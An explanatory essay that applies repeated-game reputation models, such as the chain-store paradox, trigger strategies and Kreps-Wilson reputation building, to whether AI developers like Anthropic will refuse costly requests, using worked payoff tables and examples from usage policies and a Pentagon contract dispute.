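# What reputation models in repeated games predict about AI developers refusing costly requests

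## Costly requests and the games that describe them

Reputation models are a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They describe someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of choice in front of an audience, and who may give something up today to influence what the audience expects later. Economists developed the classic versions around 1980, mainly to determine whether a large firm would ever fight small rivals at a loss to deter later ones. AI developers face a similar choice when users, businesses and governments ask them for harmful answers, looser rules or contracts without safeguards, since agreeing would often benefit the developer.

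A costly request is one that is costly to refuse, because granting it would bring the developer money, favour or relief from pressure. The requester is whoever makes it. Customers are the wider group of everyone who buys the developer's service and may care how it treats requesters. If refusing loses money, a self-interested developer needs a later benefit to make up the loss. Outsiders who hear the developer promise to keep refusing need some reason to think that this benefit exists and is large enough.

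### Refusing a prompt, a use and a contract

The smallest refusals concern single prompts. Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits modifying biological agents to optimise their transmissibility, and the company runs real-time safeguards that may block an answer. One such refusal irritates a user and at worst loses Anthropic a subscription. The cost adds up over many users, though, partly because safeguards also block people doing legitimate work. The policy states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, and Anthropic lets some life scientists and security specialists apply for adjusted safeguards.

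Anthropic's usage policy refuses a whole class of uses before anyone asks. It bars customers from using Claude to track people without their consent, including for predictive policing and battlefield management. Anthropic loses business as a result, since firms that sell such systems have to build on another company's model. But the company revises the policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the version that took effect on 12 November, and described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Anthropic also reserves the right to tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards in the contract adequate. The ban therefore tells a police agency less about what Anthropic would refuse in a negotiation than about what it refuses now.

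A single refusal can be expensive when a contract is at stake. In February 2026 the US Department of War insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive declined to drop the company's exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Amodei also writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue in an unrelated refusal, when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure comes from the company, which has a motive to advertise its sacrifices if it hopes to profit from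 a reputation for refusing.

### Players, types and reputation

Game theorists model such cases with a stage game, a single encounter with a fixed list of moves and a payoff for every combination of moves. A repeated game is the stage game played period after period. The developer is a long-lived player, which takes part in every period and cares about its payoffs in all of them. Requesters and customers are initially assumed to be short-lived players, who each take part in one period, know what happened earlier, and care only about that period's payoff. This description also fits a large crowd of small buyers, none of whom expects to influence the developer's future conduct, but it fits a defence ministry poorly.

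The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 next period counts as 1.8 now, and a payoff of 2 in every period forever, starting now, counts as 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A developer has a lower δ if it is short of cash or doubts it will still be in business next year.

Outsiders do not know what kind of developer they are dealing with, and reputation models represent this uncertainty with types. A strategic type refuses a costly request only when refusing serves its long-run payoff, while a committed type always refuses. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), the standard survey of the field, calls the strategic type "normal" and gives the committed type a fixed strategy but no payoffs. The developer's reputation is the probability that others assign to its being the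 committed type. The survey distinguishes this from a looser usage, in which people who behave well because they fear retaliation are "maintaining a reputation". In that usage, "reputation" is an interpretation of good behaviour that the model already contains, and it adds nothing to the analysis.

It is hard for outsiders to tell a committed type from a strategic one. Amodei wrote of the department's demand that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". A committed type would write that, but so would a strategic type that expected to gain from looking committed, so the sentence alone should not change anyone's estimate of the developer's type much. A record of refusals that a strategic type would not have found worthwhile could change it, though much depends on how people interpret that record.

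### The deterrence game

In the deterrence game, the requester first decides whether to make a request. If the requester makes one, the developer either refuses or grants it. Otherwise, the period ends.

| What happens | Developer's payoff | Requester's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The requester does not ask | 2 | 0 |
| The requester asks, the developer refuses | −1 | −1 |
| The requester asks, the developer grants | 0 | 1 |

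This is the chain-store game as it appears in Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, with numbers in place of letters. In the original story, a firm may enter a market held by a chain of shops, and the chain can either fight a price war or make room. Here the developer plays the role of the chain, and making a request corresponds to entering the market.

A refusal hurts both sides. The developer loses a sale or makes an enemy. The requester has wasted effort and may suffer worse, since Anthropic's policy says it may warn users, throttle or suspend their access, or terminate it when it suspects a violation. Granting the request avoids the conflict, but the developer's payoff is still 2 lower than if the request had never come, for example because it now shares responsibility for a harmful use.

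If the requester thinks the developer will refuse with probability *p*, the expected payoff from asking is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*, and the payoff from not asking is 0. So the requester asks if *p* is below one half and doesn't ask if it is above.

Played once, the game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player could do better by changing plans alone. In the first, the requester asks and the developer grants the request. In the second, the requester doesn't ask because the developer plans to refuse. The developer loses nothing by planning to refuse, since the plan is never tested. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, reject the second equilibrium as implausible. Once the requester makes a request, the developer gets −1 for refusing and 0 for granting, so it would grant the request, and a requester who knows these payoffs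 will ask.

The developer lacks a credible commitment, an announced course of action that others have reason to expect it to follow. If it could publicly bind itself to refusing, requesters would stay away and it would earn 2. Economists call this amount the commitment payoff, or the Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that gain by moving first.

A developer that faces repeated requests has a reason to refuse that it lacks in a single encounter, because refusing may deter later requests. Refusing lowers its payoff by 1 compared with granting, and each later request it deters raises its payoff by 2. If refusing today deterred only the next request, it would still be worthwhile for any developer with a discount factor δ above one half, since then 2δ > 1. It is harder to show that the next requester has any reason to be deterred.

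### The trust game

The trust game adds a customer and is Mailath and Samuelson's "product-choice game" under new names. In their version, a firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. In the AI version, somebody makes a costly request in every period, and the developer refuses or grants it while a customer decides how much to entrust to the developer. For example, a hospital could connect its patient records to the model or use it only for drafting letters. The customer chooses without seeing what the developer does in the same period. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first.

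| | The customer entrusts | The customer does not entrust |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer refuses** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **The developer grants** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Granting earns the developer 3 rather than 2 if the customer entrusts, and 1 rather than 0 if the customer holds back, so granting is a strictly dominant action. The customer's choice depends on the probability *p* of a refusal. Entrusting is worth 3*p* on average, and holding back is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so the customer entrusts when *p* exceeds one half. (The requester in the deterrence game switches at the same point only by coincidence of the chosen numbers.) A customer who knows the developer's payoffs and expects to deal with it only once will hold back, the developer will grant, and each will get 1. Both would do better if the developer refused and the customer entrusted, which would give the developer 2 and the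 customer 3.

The commitment payoff is also 2 here if the developer can commit only to one fixed action. A developer that could commit to refusing just over half the time would do better. Customers would still entrust, and the developer would earn 2 when it refused and 3 when it complied, for an average close to 2.5. The most profitable promise in this game is therefore the weakest one that customers will accept, which is relevant when a company says in general terms that its safeguards are strict.

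The two games have the same commitment payoffs but give the developer different reasons to refuse. In the deterrence game, the developer would prefer not to receive requests, and it refuses in order to discourage future ones. This doesn't depend on third parties caring about the refusal. In the trust game, the developer welcomes the request because granting it is profitable in itself. However patient the developer is, it has a reason to refuse only if customers value the refusal enough to bring it more business.

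The two games also differ in how many refusals can be observed. When deterrence works, requests stop, so there are no further refusals to observe. In the trust game, a developer has to keep refusing every period and takes a loss each time.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one game. The Chinese-linked revenue that Anthropic gave up looks like the trust game, because the money was available and any return had to come from other customers or from governments. A user who keeps probing a model for a way round its safeguards looks more like a requester in the deterrence game, since the developer would prefer that the attempts not happen. The contract dispute has features of both games. The exact payoff numbers are only illustrations, and for some purposes they hardly matter. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, observes that only each player's ranking of the outcomes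 is important in the chain-store game. The rankings do matter, so anyone who applies either game to a real developer has to defend them.

### Selten's chain-store paradox

The deterrence game derives from an example that the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. Rosenthal (1981) gives the details in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide one at a time, in a fixed order, whether to open a shop, and everyone sees all earlier moves. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, both earn 2 when the chain responds peacefully and 0 when it responds aggressively. The payoffs differ from those in the deterrence game, but each side ranks the outcomes in the same order in both games.

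Selten showed that, contrary to common sense, the chain can't scare off later entrants by fighting the first few if the players know one another's payoffs and know which town comes last. He used backward induction, which means solving the final period first and then working towards the start. With 20 requesters in the deterrence game, the method works as follows.

Suppose requester 20, the last one, asks. Refusing would bring the developer −1 and granting would bring 0. Refusing can't deter later requesters because there are none, so the developer grants the request. Requester 20 expects this and asks, since a granted request brings it 1 and not asking brings it 0.

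For the reasons just given, requester 20 will ask and get what it wants whatever happens in period 19. Refusing requester 19 as a warning would therefore lower the developer's payoff by 1 and change nothing afterwards. So the developer grants the request, and requester 19, foreseeing this, asks. The same reasoning applies to requester 18, then requester 17, and so on back to the first. All 20 ask, the developer grants every request, and its total payoff is 0, where 20 periods without requests would have given it 40. The result is the same with a thousand requesters, since the induction just has more steps.

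The trust game breaks down in the same way. Mailath and Samuelson note that when the last period is known, backward induction leaves only one equilibrium, in which the developer grants and the customer holds back in every period. Over 20 periods the developer earns 20, half of what it would have earned if it had refused and customers had trusted it.

The argument needs more than players who happen to know the payoffs. It needs the payoffs, and everyone's good sense in pursuing them, to be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Requester 1 has to be sure of what requester 2 will conclude about requester 3, down a chain of 20. Under that assumption, as Trockel remarks, the players have nothing to learn. A store cannot persuade entrants that it is a natural fighter when they already know that it is not. Kreps and Wilson locate the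 trouble in the same place. Each market is independent of the others, and the model contains nothing that would let conduct in one of them affect a rational decision in the next. (They went on to supply the missing link by making entrants slightly unsure of the store's payoffs.)

Selten accepted the logic but did not believe the conclusion. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, he presented the game as an example where well-informed players could not be expected to behave as the theory prescribes, and he warned readers not to take the shop story as a model of a real situation. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his account of how people reacted. Selten wrote that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself if he were the chain store. Most people seemed to share this inclination, including mathematically trained colleagues. These colleagues granted that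 the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". Selten concluded that the limits of human rationality had to explain this.

The reluctance may not be a failure of reasoning, however. Wolitzky asks what entrant 101 should do in a game of 1,000 periods if the first 100 entrants all came in and the store fought every one. By backward induction, the entrant should come in too because the store won't fight, but that prediction has just failed 100 times in a row. Trockel calculates the store's payoff. If it fights the first seven entrants and this keeps out the next nine, it earns 45 from those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it would get from 20 peaceful responses. With the payoffs of the deterrence game, the developer loses 7 from seven refusals and gains 18 from nine quiet periods, so it is 11 ahead even if it grants the last four requests. Because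 this strategy does so well if requesters believe in it, trying it is not clearly irrational, and a requester who sees the developer trying it has reason to be cautious.

Rosenthal thought the mistake was to treat other people's moves as certain. Suppose requester 20 sees some small chance that the developer will refuse even the last request. A refusal in period 19 might then raise that estimate and deter requester 20, so the developer loses a little less by refusing than it seemed to. Requester 19 should therefore think a refusal somewhat more likely, and even a fairly small doubt about the last period can grow with each earlier period until most requesters don't ask. This result depends on the assumption that people are more likely to depart from their best move when little is at stake. Rosenthal admitted that any particular formula for this might be hard to believe.

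The induction also needs a last period that everyone knows in advance. Rosenthal pointed out that economists often model firms as planning over an endless horizon, and suspected that a real firm would behave much the same early in a very long game as in an endless one. In the formal theory the two games differ greatly, because the induction starts from the final period and an endless game has none. An AI developer may go bankrupt or leave a market, but it usually does not know which costly request will be its last, and neither do the people making the requests.

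## Loss of trade as a punishment for granting requests

Suppose the trust game has no fixed end but is otherwise unchanged. Everyone knows the payoffs and knows that the developer is the strategic type, so nobody thinks it might refuse on principle. It may still refuse in every period if granting a request would lose it enough trade.

### The trigger strategy

Customers can make that threat with a trigger strategy. They trust the developer in the first period and continue until they learn that it has granted a harmful request. After that, no customer trusts it again. The developer refuses harmful requests as long as customers trust it and grants every request once they have stopped.

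The threat of losing trade works only if both sides would follow through after a concession. They would, because once a concession is known, each side expects the other to act as it would in a single encounter. The developer then grants requests, customers withhold trade, and neither side gains by changing its behavior alone.

A developer that always refuses requests earns 2 in every period. If it grants one and customers find out by the next period, it earns 3 once and 1 in every period afterwards. Granting the request therefore raises its earnings by 1 today and lowers them by 1 in each later period. Those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor, so refusing is at least as profitable as granting if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means a δ of at least 0.5. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general rule that the one-time gain from breaking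 the pattern must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the loss per period that follows.

Customers will not always find out. Let *q* be the probability that they learn of a concession, and assume for now that they never suspect one that did not happen. The expected loss is then *q* times as large, and the condition becomes

*q* × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If customers are certain to learn of a concession, the minimum discount factor δ is again 0.5. If they learn of only one concession in ten, the minimum rises to about 0.91. A developer that grants repeated requests is more likely to be caught eventually, but the threshold stays the same because each concession offers the same gain at the same risk.

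If the developer discounts the future at a rate *r* per period, then δ = 1/(1 + *r*), and the condition for refusing reduces to *r* ≤ *q*. With yearly periods and a one-in-ten chance of detection, a developer that discounts at 8% a year would refuse and one that discounts at 15% would grant. A young company with a 15% chance of going bankrupt each year would also grant, however much its managers care about the long run.

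Some requests are also worth far more than 1. If a one-off request would bring in 10, the punishment deters a developer from granting it only if δ is at least 10/11, again about 0.91, even if detection is certain. The punishment may therefore fail to deter a developer from quietly loosening a filter, which earns little but may never be discovered, or from accepting a defence contract, which is hard to hide but may be worth more than the business of the customers who would leave over it.

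### Shorter punishments

Permanently refusing to trade with a developer is risky if customers can be wrong about whether it granted a request. A user might trick a model into giving an answer that its developer meant to refuse, and customers who mistook this for a concession would stop trading with the developer forever. They could instead stop for a fixed number of periods and then return.

If detection is certain, losing trade for one period is never enough to make the developer refuse. The developer gains 1 now by granting the request and loses 1 next period, which it values now at δ, less than 1. It values two periods of lost trade at δ + δ², which reaches 1 when δ is about 0.62. The table shows the lowest δ at which the developer refuses for several lengths of punishment.

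| Chance of detection | 1 period | 2 periods | 3 periods | 20 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | never | never | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | never | never | never | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The developer expects to lose less than *q* from each period of a boycott, so the boycott has to last more than 1/*q* periods to deter concessions. If customers learn of one concession in ten, a boycott of ten periods or fewer can't deter even the most patient developer, while one of twenty periods works almost as well as a permanent one.

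### Whether customers would leave

The analysis so far assumes that customers can leave at no cost. In practice, a hospital that has connected its patient records to an AI model would have to move them, retrain its staff and test a replacement. Leaving a developer that grants requests gains the hospital 1 in each period. If the hospital considers only the current period, it leaves only if the move costs less than 1. If it looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, the gains are worth 10 in total, so it will accept a cost of up to 10.

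The punishment fails if too many customers stay. In the trust game, customers' trust is worth 2 per period to the developer, and granting is worth 1. If a share *f* of customers leaves after a known concession and the rest stay, the developer can then grant freely and earn 2(1 − *f*) + 1 per period, compared with 2 for refusing. When half of the customers leave, the two amounts are equal, and no developer would refuse, however patient. When three quarters leave, the developer refuses only if δ is at least 0.67, even if concessions are always detected.

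The developer could also pay customers to stay. If a customer holds back after a concession, the customer and the developer each get 1. If the customer keeps entrusting in return for a discount of 1.5, each gets 1.5, although the developer now grants every request. Wolitzky describes a similar problem in a model of informal lending that Karlan and colleagues tested in two Peruvian shantytowns. In that model, a borrower who defaults can pay third parties to remain on good terms. If a developer expects to keep its customers with this discount, a concession lowers its payoff by only 0.5 per period, and the required δ again rises to 0.67.

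Customers may also return too early. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies lenders who see a borrower's recent record and care only about the current loan. Suppose a default stays on the record for five years. In the fifth year, the borrower is about to have a clean record, so it has as much reason to repay as someone who never defaulted. A lender who can see that the record is about to clear makes the loan. Exclusion then lasts only four years, which puts a borrower in the fourth year in the same position. Repeating this reasoning removes the punishment entirely, and with it the reason to repay. The result holds for every equilibrium that survives small random changes in the payoffs.

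Lenders do better with less information about when a borrower defaulted. If they know only that the default happened at some point in the past five years, they can't pick out borrowers who are nearly rehabilitated. The pool also includes recent defaulters, who have more reason to default again because most of their exclusion still lies ahead. If the exclusion is long enough, it makes sense for lenders to turn away the whole pool. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus limit how long the bureaus can report bad information. An AI developer's record would be hard to blur in this way, because there are only a few large developers and anyone can look up when a scandal happened.

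### Punishment by customers who were not harmed

The developer in the trust game loses nothing unless more than half of its customers leave, and a harmful answer usually hurts far fewer than that. The punishment therefore depends on customers who weren't harmed. Economists call this community enforcement. An early paper on it, Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, even when people keep changing partners, if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises these labels systematically.

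Without labels, news of cheating has to spread through behaviour. Wolitzky surveys models in which people meet at random and know only what happened in their own encounters. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating others, who do the same, until cooperation collapses everywhere. Fear of this collapse is supposed to deter people from cheating first. This mechanism is harder to apply to buyers and sellers, because a buyer who gets shoddy goods in the first period has no reason to think that other sellers have cheated too, and so keeps buying. And in a large enough population, cooperation breaks down almost completely if each person has even a small fixed chance of being someone who always cheats.

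AI developers are few and well known, so they resemble rated sellers on eBay more than strangers who meet at random. On eBay, a cheated buyer leaves a bad rating and other buyers stay away. Sellers used to retaliate with bad ratings, until eBay switched to rating only sellers in 2008. Costly requests create a different reporting problem. The person who sees the concession is often the requester, who got what they asked for and has no reason to tell anyone. This may keep *q* low even when everyone would punish a concession they knew about.

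A record also has to be clear enough to interpret. In many social dilemmas, a bare list of someone's past actions is ambiguous, because an uncooperative act may have been a deserved punishment of somebody else. Wolitzky explains that this ambiguity matters less when people punish by declining to trade, since nobody is tempted to stop trading with a partner they expect to behave well. The trust game has this property because a customer who holds back from a developer that refuses gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (2020) defines permanent ostracism for markets like this. Each trader keeps a personal list of those it considers guilty, and if buyers move first, only sellers can end up on a list. A buyer who continues to trade with a guilty seller faces no penalty, so buyers must have their own reasons to stop.

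Developers write much of their own record. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), players likewise choose which signals about their past actions to disclose. The most cooperation that a community can sustain then does not always increase when its members expect to remain active longer. In the trigger strategy, by contrast, a longer horizon always makes refusing easier to sustain.

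If news does spread, customers in one market can help to deter concessions in another. Wolitzky takes this argument from Bernheim and Whinston's work on firms that compete in several markets. Suppose a developer could gain 1 by granting a request in the consumer market and 1.8 by granting one from a defence ministry, and would lose 1 per period in either market if customers there stopped trusting it. With δ = 0.6, losing 1 per period from the next period on is equivalent to losing 1.5 today, so defence customers alone can't deter the developer from granting the ministry's request. If customers in both markets leave after any concession, the developer loses the equivalent of 3 today, which is more than the 2.8 it would gain by granting both requests.

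### Many equilibria

A patient developer can therefore refuse forever in equilibrium, but the model gives no reason to expect this equilibrium over others. Suppose customers hold back in every period, whatever the developer has done. The developer then always grants requests, and the customers are right to hold back, so this too is an equilibrium, at every discount factor.

Many other equilibria lie in between. For example, customers might entrust and the developer refuse only in every second period, which earns the developer about 1.5 on average. Conceding then lowers its later payoffs by 1 in every second period, so it refuses when expected to if δ is at least 0.71. Mailath and Samuelson state that if the firm is patient enough, every payoff between 1 and 2 is an equilibrium payoff. This is an instance of the folk theorem, a family of results showing that sufficiently patient players can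 sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

The pattern could also depend on who is asking. Customers might expect a developer to refuse members of the public who ask about weapons but to give governments whatever they want. They would then punish only departures from that pattern, so the developer would lose no trade by conceding to a government. Wolitzky mentions what Bowles and Gintis call the "missing choreographer" problem, the question of how people come to coordinate on one equilibrium. A published usage policy might partly solve this problem by specifying which concessions customers should treat as breaches, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe that other customers will leave.

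A long record of refusals doesn't help either. As Mailath and Samuelson point out, the game that remains after any history is identical to the original one, so customers who have watched a hundred refusals have no more reason to expect another than if they had watched none. If customers have settled on distrust, a developer that refuses earns 0 instead of 1.

The deterrence game has the same problem. Requesters might stay away until the developer first grants a request, and then all ask from that point on. Refusing a request then lowers the developer's payoff by 1 in that period but preserves 2 in every later period, so the developer refuses if δ is at least one third. But there is also an equilibrium in which every requester asks and the developer grants every request.

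### Evolutionary models of users, developers and media

Evolutionary game theory is one way to study which pattern a population ends up in. Its models usually assume that people copy whichever strategies earn more, and they track how common each strategy becomes. Several recent papers apply this approach to AI users and developers, but they model whether a developer builds a safe product rather than whether it refuses requests. An unsafe product harms the user who adopts it, whereas a granted request pleases the requester and may harm someone else. The models are therefore most relevant where the customers who could leave are also the ones at risk, as with a hospital whose patient data might leak.

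Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, come closest to the trigger strategy. A user and a developer interact for several rounds. Building safely costs the developer *c*. Building unsafely avoids that cost but brings a sanction *v*, which represents fines or liability. Checking on the developer costs the user ε each time. Users have five strategies:

- Always adopt and never check.
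- Never adopt.
- Adopt at first, check every round, and continue only if the developer was safe.
- Do the same until the developer has been safe for several rounds in a row, then adopt regardless and check only occasionally.
- Check every round until the developer has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then stay away and check only occasionally.

In the main simulations, adoption is worth 4 to the developer, *c* is 0.5, *v* is 0.1 and there are ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from a user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who always does, because that user leaves after the first round. While users keep checking, lost trade is a much stronger deterrent than the sanction. But once developers are safe, checking costs money and reveals nothing new. Users who skip it do better, so others copy them, and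 unsafe development becomes profitable again.

Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run regimes. If unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI, a population can settle into a state where developers are unsafe and nobody adopts AI. If unsafe AI is better than nothing and *v* is below *c*, everyone may adopt unsafe products. The third regime, in which everyone adopts safe products, is stable only if *v* exceeds *c*. In this model, then, the threat of lost trade can't sustain safety indefinitely without outside sanctions, because users stop making the checks that the threat depends on.

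The cost of checking still affects how behavior changes over time. Even with *v* at a fifth of *c*, simulated developers quickly became safe when that cost was low. At ε = 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at ε = 1 adoption collapsed. In other simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. More experimentation made safety more durable, and when the rate of experimentation was high, 56% of developers were still safe at ε = 2. The model treats all developers as interchangeable and leaves out incidents that only some people can see. Both are serious simplifications for an industry with a few secretive firms.

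Most users can't inspect a developer themselves. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models journalists who do it for them, with no government enforcement. Users can pay to follow a careful outlet, follow a free one that guesses at random, or ignore the media and either always or never adopt the AI. In the main runs, the careful outlet is right 90% of the time and each sale is worth 0.4 to the developer. If all users followed that outlet, a safe developer would sell to 90% of them and an unsafe one to 10%, so being safe would be more profitable if it cost less than 0.32. In the simulated populations, where some users follow no outlet, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25.

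Users become less vigilant here too. Careful reporting makes developers safe, so users stop paying for it and adopt every system. Unsafe developers then return, which makes the reporting valuable again. The outcome also depends on the starting conditions. In one comparison, a population in which half of the developers were initially safe entered this cycle, while one that started with 45% ended with no safe developers and no adoption. Of roughly 1.17 million starting points, 38.6% led to that second outcome. In simulations where individuals occasionally switched strategies at random, however, populations could recover from it.

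Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also cite real cases in which press coverage changed a company's conduct. After a Vox investigation, for example, OpenAI removed contract clauses that kept departing employees from disparaging it. The case shows that a developer may respond to bad publicity, but not that customers left or that OpenAI expected them to.

Journalists need a reason to investigate as well. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues' *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), commentators gain when they judge a developer correctly and lose when they are wrong. If they always report the facts about developers, users come to trust them and developers build safely without formal regulation. If commentators can guess instead, investigating must improve their expected payoff by more than it costs. Suppose all users follow their advice, guesses are wrong half the time, and a correct verdict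 earns 1 while a wrong one loses 1. Investigating then raises a commentator's expected payoff by 1 before its cost is subtracted, so it is worthwhile only if that cost is less than 1. When the incentives are too weak, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. The detection probability *q* in the trigger strategy therefore depends partly on whether anyone profits from uncovering concessions.

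In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play user, developer and regulator. The models tended to trust and cooperate less than the evolutionary theory predicted, which may reflect their training more than how real customers behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development for neglecting its social context, and lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

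## How a run of refusals changes beliefs

Customers who follow the trigger strategy learn nothing from a hundred refusals, because they know from the start that the developer is strategic. Two independent papers from 1982 dropped that assumption. Kreps and Wilson let a chain store's rivals suspect that it might enjoy a price war. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts let them suspect that it might fight as a rule, regardless of profit. Even a tiny suspicion keeps nearly all rivals away if the game is long enough, because a strategic store does better by imitating the kind of store they fear.

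### What one refusal reveals

Outsiders can revise a developer's reputation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose they put probability μ on the committed type and think that a strategic developer would refuse a given request with probability *s*. If the developer refuses, its reputation becomes

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)*s*).

The new reputation is the old one divided by how likely a refusal seemed overall beforehand, so a refusal that seemed 50% likely doubles it.

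If a developer's reputation is 1% and every strategic developer would also have refused (*s* = 1), a refusal leaves it at 1%. The refusal raises it to about 2% if *s* is 0.5, to about 9% if *s* is 0.1, and to 100% if outsiders were sure that a strategic developer would grant the request (*s* = 0).

A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent therefore does little for its developer's reputation, because almost any developer would want that refusal, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad press. Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms could have moved opinion further. An outsider who began at 1% and thought a strategic developer had a 20% chance of refusing should have ended at about 4.8%. An outsider who thought Anthropic expected the publicity to win it customers would have set *s* above 20% and learned less from the refusal.

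Bayes' rule also explains why Selten's backward induction fails once requesters have any doubt about the developer's type. Suppose a strategic developer facing 20 requesters planned to grant every request. A single refusal would then convince everyone that the developer was the tough type, as Wolitzky points out for the chain store. The developer would lose 1 by refusing the first requester and gain 38 from the 19 quiet periods that followed, so it would abandon its plan. It can't plan to refuse everyone either, because it gains nothing by refusing the last requester.

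### Twenty requesters and a 1% doubt

Halving the requester's payoffs turns the deterrence game into Kreps and Wilson's model without changing anyone's decisions. Suppose there are 20 requesters, the developer doesn't discount future payoffs, and its initial reputation is 1%. In equilibrium, a requester stays away if the developer's reputation is above (1/2)ⁿ and asks if it is below, where *n* is the number of requesters left, including this one. The 1/2 is the chance of refusal at which a requester is indifferent between asking and staying away.

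A reputation of 0.01 is above (1/2)⁷, which is about 0.008, and below (1/2)⁶, which is about 0.016. Requesters therefore don't ask while seven or more remain, which covers requesters 1 to 14. If one of the first 13 did ask, even a strategic developer would certainly refuse, because granting the request would reveal its type and encourage all later requesters to ask.

Requester 15 asks, expecting a refusal with probability 32%. One percentage point of this comes from the committed type and the other 31 come from the strategic type, which has to choose at random in equilibrium. If the strategic type were sure to grant, a refusal would prove commitment and keep the last five requesters away. The developer would then gain 10 and lose only 1 by refusing, so it would prefer to refuse. If it were sure to refuse, a refusal would reveal nothing about its type. Its reputation would still be 1%, so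 requester 16 would ask, and the developer would have lost 1 for no benefit.

The developer therefore grants requester 15's request with probability 68%. If it does, everyone learns that it is strategic, and the last five requesters all ask and get what they want. If it refuses, its reputation rises to 0.01/0.32 = (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1%, so requester 16 is indifferent and asks half the time. The table shows a developer that receives a request in every remaining period and keeps refusing.

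| Requester | Reputation before | Chance of refusal, both types together | Chance that a strategic developer refuses | Reputation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | 32% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 50% | 48% | 6.3% |
| 17 | 6.3% | 50% | 47% | 12.5% |
| 18 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| 19 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

If one of requesters 16 to 19 stays away, the reputation doesn't change. The next requester then faces the same reputation with less time left, and is sure to ask.

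The strategic developer earns 2 in each of the first 14 periods and nothing on average afterwards, for a total of 28. It would earn 0 without the doubt and 40 with a public commitment. With 1,000 requesters, only the last six would ever ask, and the developer would earn 1,988 out of a possible 2,000.

In a long game, a smaller initial reputation deters almost as many requesters. If the reputation is one in a thousand, requesters stay away while 10 or more remain. If it is one in a million, they stay away while 20 or more remain. Halving the reputation adds only about one requester who might ask. But in a short game the difference is large. With 20 requesters and a reputation of one in a million, only the first stays away.

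### When a refusal is worth its cost

Suppose somebody makes a request by mistake during the quiet periods. Refusing lowers the strategic developer's immediate payoff by 1 but preserves the quiet periods still to come. If requester 1 makes the mistake, refusing leaves the developer 25 better off than granting. The advantage falls to 5 for requester 11 and 1 for requester 13, and it disappears at requester 14. Refusing is therefore worth the most when many requests lie ahead, whether the company is new or ten years old.

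A foreseeable end weakens refusal for the same reason. If a developer has announced that it will leave a market or retire a product, its remaining refusals there protect very little. The models therefore predict that requesters who know this will press harder, even before the developer makes its first concession.

Kreps and Wilson find that mild impatience changes little in this version of the game. With a discount factor above one half, play follows the same pattern, except that indifferent requesters randomise differently. With a discount factor below one third, a strategic developer grants the first request it gets. This threshold is the same as in the endless game where everyone knows the developer's type. Requesters then stay away only if they think the developer is more likely than not to be the committed type.

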